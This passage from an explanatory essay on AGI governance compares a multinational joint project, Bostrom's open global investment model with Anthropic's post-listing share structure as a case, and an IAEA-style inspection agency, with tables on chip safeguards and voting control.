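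Hausenloy and colleagues share Bostrom's worry that a large membership would increase the risk of leaks. They would invite every country to join the ban but only a carefully chosen group of researchers to do the most advanced work. Results would also be checked before being shared with researchers from member states. But governments can't oversee research they aren't allowed to see, so most members would have to take the word of the few countries with people inside, which is close to their position today.

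Technical safeguards could reduce the need for trust. The table shows how ready they were, according to Belfield in 2024 and, for remote attestation, Scher and colleagues in 2025.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the key to the weights | One member unlocking stored weights alone | Established cryptography |
| Secure enclaves, protected areas inside a chip | A data centre's operator copying weights in use | Common on ordinary chips, less so on the most advanced AI chips |
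| Shared control of chips | A large training run that some members have not approved | Needed more research |
| Remote attestation, in which chips report what they are running | Secret misuse of chips | Early stages |
| Chips that stop without a regular digital permit | A member taking over the data centres | Needed more research |

Most of these features have to be built into new chips, so they would not cover the millions that companies already own. Remote attestation could also fail if inspectors didn't know where the chips were, since an owner could refuse to install the software. Governments that started a joint project in the next year or two would have to rely mostly on guards, inspectors and each other's promises.

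### The price of American consent

The three plans show how much shared control would have to go to make an agreement more likely.

| | Multinational AGI Consortium | Intelsat for AGI | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The United States, China and every other country that could host a rival | The United States and eight allies at first | The United States, some allies and leading companies |
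| What other countries control | Collective control, with no voting rules set out | Four founders can block major decisions | Nothing formally, but they can complain or leave |
| Where the computers are | One very secure site, or a few laboratories | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | The United States |
| What happens to rivals | A worldwide ban | A ban for members, trade penalties for others | Last in line for the best chips |

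Forethought argues that MacAskill's compromise keeps most of the benefits, because allies need real influence over only a few decisions. This is plausible if the main aim is to prevent a dictatorship. Four allies could refuse to approve an AI designed to be loyal to the US president, and that veto might matter more than their votes on budgets. But people also wanted a joint project so that the world could share the benefits and the decisions. A project in which one country has most of the votes and more than 90% of humanity has almost none is only modestly better for that purpose than an American one.

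The veto would also do little to protect the allies unless they could enforce it. The United States can easily agree to limits that it could ignore after building AGI, when they would matter most. Shared kill switches and chips that need foreign permission might protect the allies, but they are the parts of the plan that Washington is most likely to refuse.

Some Americans might want limits that their own government could not escape. An allied veto could protect them from a president who tried to use AGI to stay in power, and MacAskill suggests that the veto could help recruit researchers who distrust the president. However, the president would have to agree to the limits. A president who was about to leave office and feared what a successor might do would have more reason to agree than one who expected to be in charge when the project succeeded.

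## Shares in companies or inspection of companies: the alternatives to a joint project

A joint project needs the United States to share AGI with other governments, and the more evenly it would have to share, the less likely it is to agree. Bostrom objects that a joint project is harder to set up than the alternatives, so the alternatives deserve the same scrutiny. The two main ones are that companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, or that companies build it while an international agency inspects their work.

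### How open global investment would work

Bostrom calls his own model open global investment. One or more companies, probably American, would develop AGI under rules that the host government sets. People, pension funds and governments anywhere could buy shares. In his example, a single country could own perhaps 20% of a company, and rivals such as China would be welcome to invest. Anyone might be able to buy shares with one vote each, while only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with ten votes each.

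The host government could still block a dangerous model, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom suggests several ways to make the promise believable. The company could put data centres and model weights in several countries. It could also install kill switches that stop the American data centres unless enough foreign governments keep sending a signed message.

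He describes all this as "basically the status quo" with improvements, and that is its main practical advantage. It needs no treaty and no government money, and the AI companies would keep most of what they have. He also wants influential people to own shares, because they would then oppose any attempt to seize the company. Similarly, multinational companies in countries with weak courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as co-investors.

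Bostrom argues that American law protects shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign owners can sue.

One of his own examples weakens this argument. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US army seized the land in the 1870s after gold was discovered there. The Supreme Court did not uphold an award of compensation until 1980, and it relied on the same constitutional guarantee that would protect AGI shareholders. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A government that had bought shares to gain some say over AGI might also find that money did not make up for its loss.

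### Is it fairer than a government project?

Selling AGI to whoever can pay sounds less fair than having a government run it. Bostrom answers with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If a fraction p of the world's people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged to them alone would score

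1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates that ownership of the world's shares scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. He bases this guess on the figure for all wealth, about 0.89, and on the rich owning an even larger part of the world's financial assets than of its total wealth.

The comparison is generous to the national project, since it assumes that every American would benefit equally. But it does not favour open investment over a joint project. The nine founders of MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" have about 9% of the world's population, so the project would score about 0.91 if they shared its benefits equally among their citizens, and 0 if the benefits were shared equally among everyone on Earth.

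People who own no shares would depend on other people's generosity or taxes. Bostrom suggests that charities, religious organisations and governments could buy shares on behalf of the poor, and that countries could tax their residents' dividends. He concedes that most of the tax on the company's own profits would go to the host country, which gives other governments a reason to prefer something like Intelsat. Poor countries would also have to find the money to invest. MacAskill's plan would give a small country about 0.03% of the project free, whereas the same fraction of Anthropic would have cost about $450 million when the company listed in November 2026.

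### How open the companies were by late 2026

When Bostrom published his paper in 2025, Alphabet and Meta were already public companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI raised money privately from large investors. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, for example, joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic that September, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025).

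The companies have since become much more open to investors. SpaceX, which also develops AI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). It was the largest listing in history and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI may list as early as 2027. Anthropic's sale alone, which no parliament had to approve, raised dozens of times what Europe's new laboratory has for its whole first phase.

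Outsiders gained financially, but they gained much less control. The table shows who can vote on what at Anthropic, based on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

| Share class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% in total on general matters |
| F | A company that the seven founders control | No | 50.1% on general matters |
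| T | An independent trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Alphabet | Yes | Almost none |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

Anthropic's founders could outvote an investor who owned every Class A share. A country with a fifth of those shares would have about 10% of the votes. The founders also own ordinary shares, but together they own only about 9% of the company. Their voting majority doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues more shares. It can last until fewer than three founders remain, and then through a transition of more than a year. The trust is supposed to protect the company's mission, but thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

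There is a good argument for this arrangement. Ordinary shareholders might push the company to release a profitable model before it was safe, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the structure as a way to insulate Anthropic from that pressure. But it means that people around the world can share in the company's profits without much say in what it builds. Similarly, Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta but casts about 61% of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals failed in May 2026, according to The Business Times. Bostrom's model allows founders extra votes, but he hopes that control will be spread widely too. Founders have little reason to share control unless a government makes them.

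Foreign investors face further limits. Several banks refused orders for Anthropic's shares from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly because of American rules on defence trade, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. Outside the United States, the company offered shares to the public only in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of the European Economic Area, according to 김's *블룸버그 "앤스로픽 IPO, 중국·홍콩 기관투자자 주문 배제*. Institutions elsewhere could usually buy through a bank, and excluded investors may be able to buy on the stock exchange later, as Chinese investors did with SpaceX.

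Foreign investors probably couldn't gain much influence by buying shares. Bostrom notes that the US government committee that reviews foreign investments can block a controlling stake, and sometimes a large minority stake, or restrict a foreign owner's votes and access to information. He hoped that rivals who owned part of an American AGI company would feel less need to race against it, though he accepts that they would not give up their own programmes. A small stake without influence would give China even less reason to slow down.

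### Would the United States keep its promise?

The US government has not seized an AI company, but it has interfered with one in ways that a right to compensation for seized property may not cover. The export order of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 without taking anyone's shares. In March the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually keeps for companies with ties to hostile governments. A California judge ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation, but a divided appeals court upheld a separate designation in September, according to The Business Times.

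The August ruling came within months, which gives some support to Bostrom's faith in the courts. However, shareholders would have kept their property even if they had lost. A foreign government that invests so that it can use AGI needs protection against both seizure and export controls, and property law offers little protection against the latter.

Some politicians also want the public to own part of the AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake. President Trump saw "something very interesting" in the general idea, and Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership but not at 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (2026). Officials had already held early talks with AI companies about voluntarily giving the government shares, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*.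 The government had also taken a 10% stake in the chip maker Intel in 2025. But Sanders's plan was unpopular with lawmakers in both parties, Chalfant reported in *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (2026).

A small voluntary stake would fit Bostrom's model, but a compulsory 50% stake taken without payment would be the kind of expropriation he wants to prevent. At Anthropic's listing price, it would transfer about $750 billion from shareholders around the world to the American public. The temptation to expropriate would grow if AGI made the companies much richer. Bostrom expects AGI companies to be more vulnerable to this than defence contractors, because they may make enormous profits while the public blames them for job losses.

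Investors who took this risk seriously would want the stronger protections, such as kill switches that foreigners control. But those are similar to the safeguards in MacAskill's plan, which he doubts the United States would accept. Open investment is therefore much easier to set up than a joint project only if outsiders are willing to rely on courts and promises. If they want physical control, the United States would have to concede about as much as it would in a joint project.

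### The objections on LessWrong

Bostrom's paper also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised other objections. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports that one of them, Wei Dai, argues that Bostrom's model rewards founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion, partly to avoid signalling that another AI company was a good idea. Anthropic was worth about 1,500 times as much when it listed, although early investors will have made less than that because the company issued many more shares after they invested.

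Bostrom replied that people had invested under the existing rules and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He suggested that governments could tax very large fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Each of Anthropic's founders was worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so none of them would owe that tax. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledge addresses part of Dai's complaint about money but not the complaint about influence.

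Another reader worried that the people who run an AGI company could use it for their own ends, whatever the other shareholders wanted. Bostrom answered that government officials also abuse their positions, and that under his model both the company and the host government can stop a dangerous project, whereas only the government can stop a national one. This is a reasonable point against a national project, but it is less persuasive against a coalition like MacAskill's, where any four of the allies could also block a major decision.

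A third objection was that the model would work badly in China, where property rights are weaker. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable. Supporters of a UN project could give the same answer to his objection to it, which is mostly about whether anyone would agree to it. His better defence is that the American version already partly exists.

Some readers also complained that open investment does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping human control. Bostrom accepts this but says every governance model has the same problem.

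### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Some AI safety campaigners would tackle that problem with an international inspection agency and consider a joint laboratory a distraction. They think the world lacks enforcement and political will, not research. In their view, a laboratory built by governments would most likely try to catch up with the companies, which would add another developer without making the existing ones safer. Merging all the leading companies into one project during a pause might help, but they do not expect the companies to agree.

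These campaigners want governments to agree first on red lines (things no developer may do) and then to create a body like the IAEA to check compliance. Governments have worked in this order before. The European Union passed its AI Act before it had settled every technical threshold, and countries signed a general convention on the ozone layer before they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit particular chemicals.

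An inspection agency would be far cheaper than a laboratory. If it employed 1,000 people at a total cost of $500,000 each, it would spend $500 million a year, a twentieth of Belfield's low estimate for a single future training run. It would also let companies keep their models and investors keep their shares.

The agency would also face much less competition, because it would not have to build a better model than anyone else. It would still have to compete for staff, and good AI researchers can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting. The consultants behind the 1946 atomic plan also feared that inspectors who did no research would fall behind the technology. Foreign inspectors inside a laboratory could also be spies, though they might need less access than people who worked there.

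Inspection would still need the leader's and governments' consent, but this would be easier to get than consent to a joint project. In the earlier example, the leader refused to join because it would have had to give up 48% of the prize. Under inspection, it would give up nothing comparable until one of its models approached a red line. Altman and Hassabis have both called for something like the IAEA. However, the United States and China would have to admit inspectors, and the current US administration rejects global governance of AI. Consent would also depend heavily on where governments drew the red lines. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons should be fairly easy to accept, because companies would lose very little. The leader might resist a ban on letting AI improve itself almost as strongly as a joint project, because that ban could take away its expected advantage.

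Diplomacy would slow the agency too. The IAEA began work eleven years after Baruch's speech, and the UN recently took eleven months to settle the details of an AI panel with no powers. Delay would harm an inspectorate less than a developer, because inspectors could still examine whatever models existed when they arrived, while a developer would have to catch up with those models. But by then companies might already have built AGI without any outside checks. The agency would also need reliable ways to tell what a data centre is doing, which are not ready.

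Inspection gives other countries no profits and little say over how companies use safe models. Governments could combine it with Bostrom's open investment model, which he expects to fit well with international standards and monitoring. Other countries would then have some protection against accidents and a chance to buy a share of the profits. The founders and the host government would still make most decisions about what to build and who may use it.
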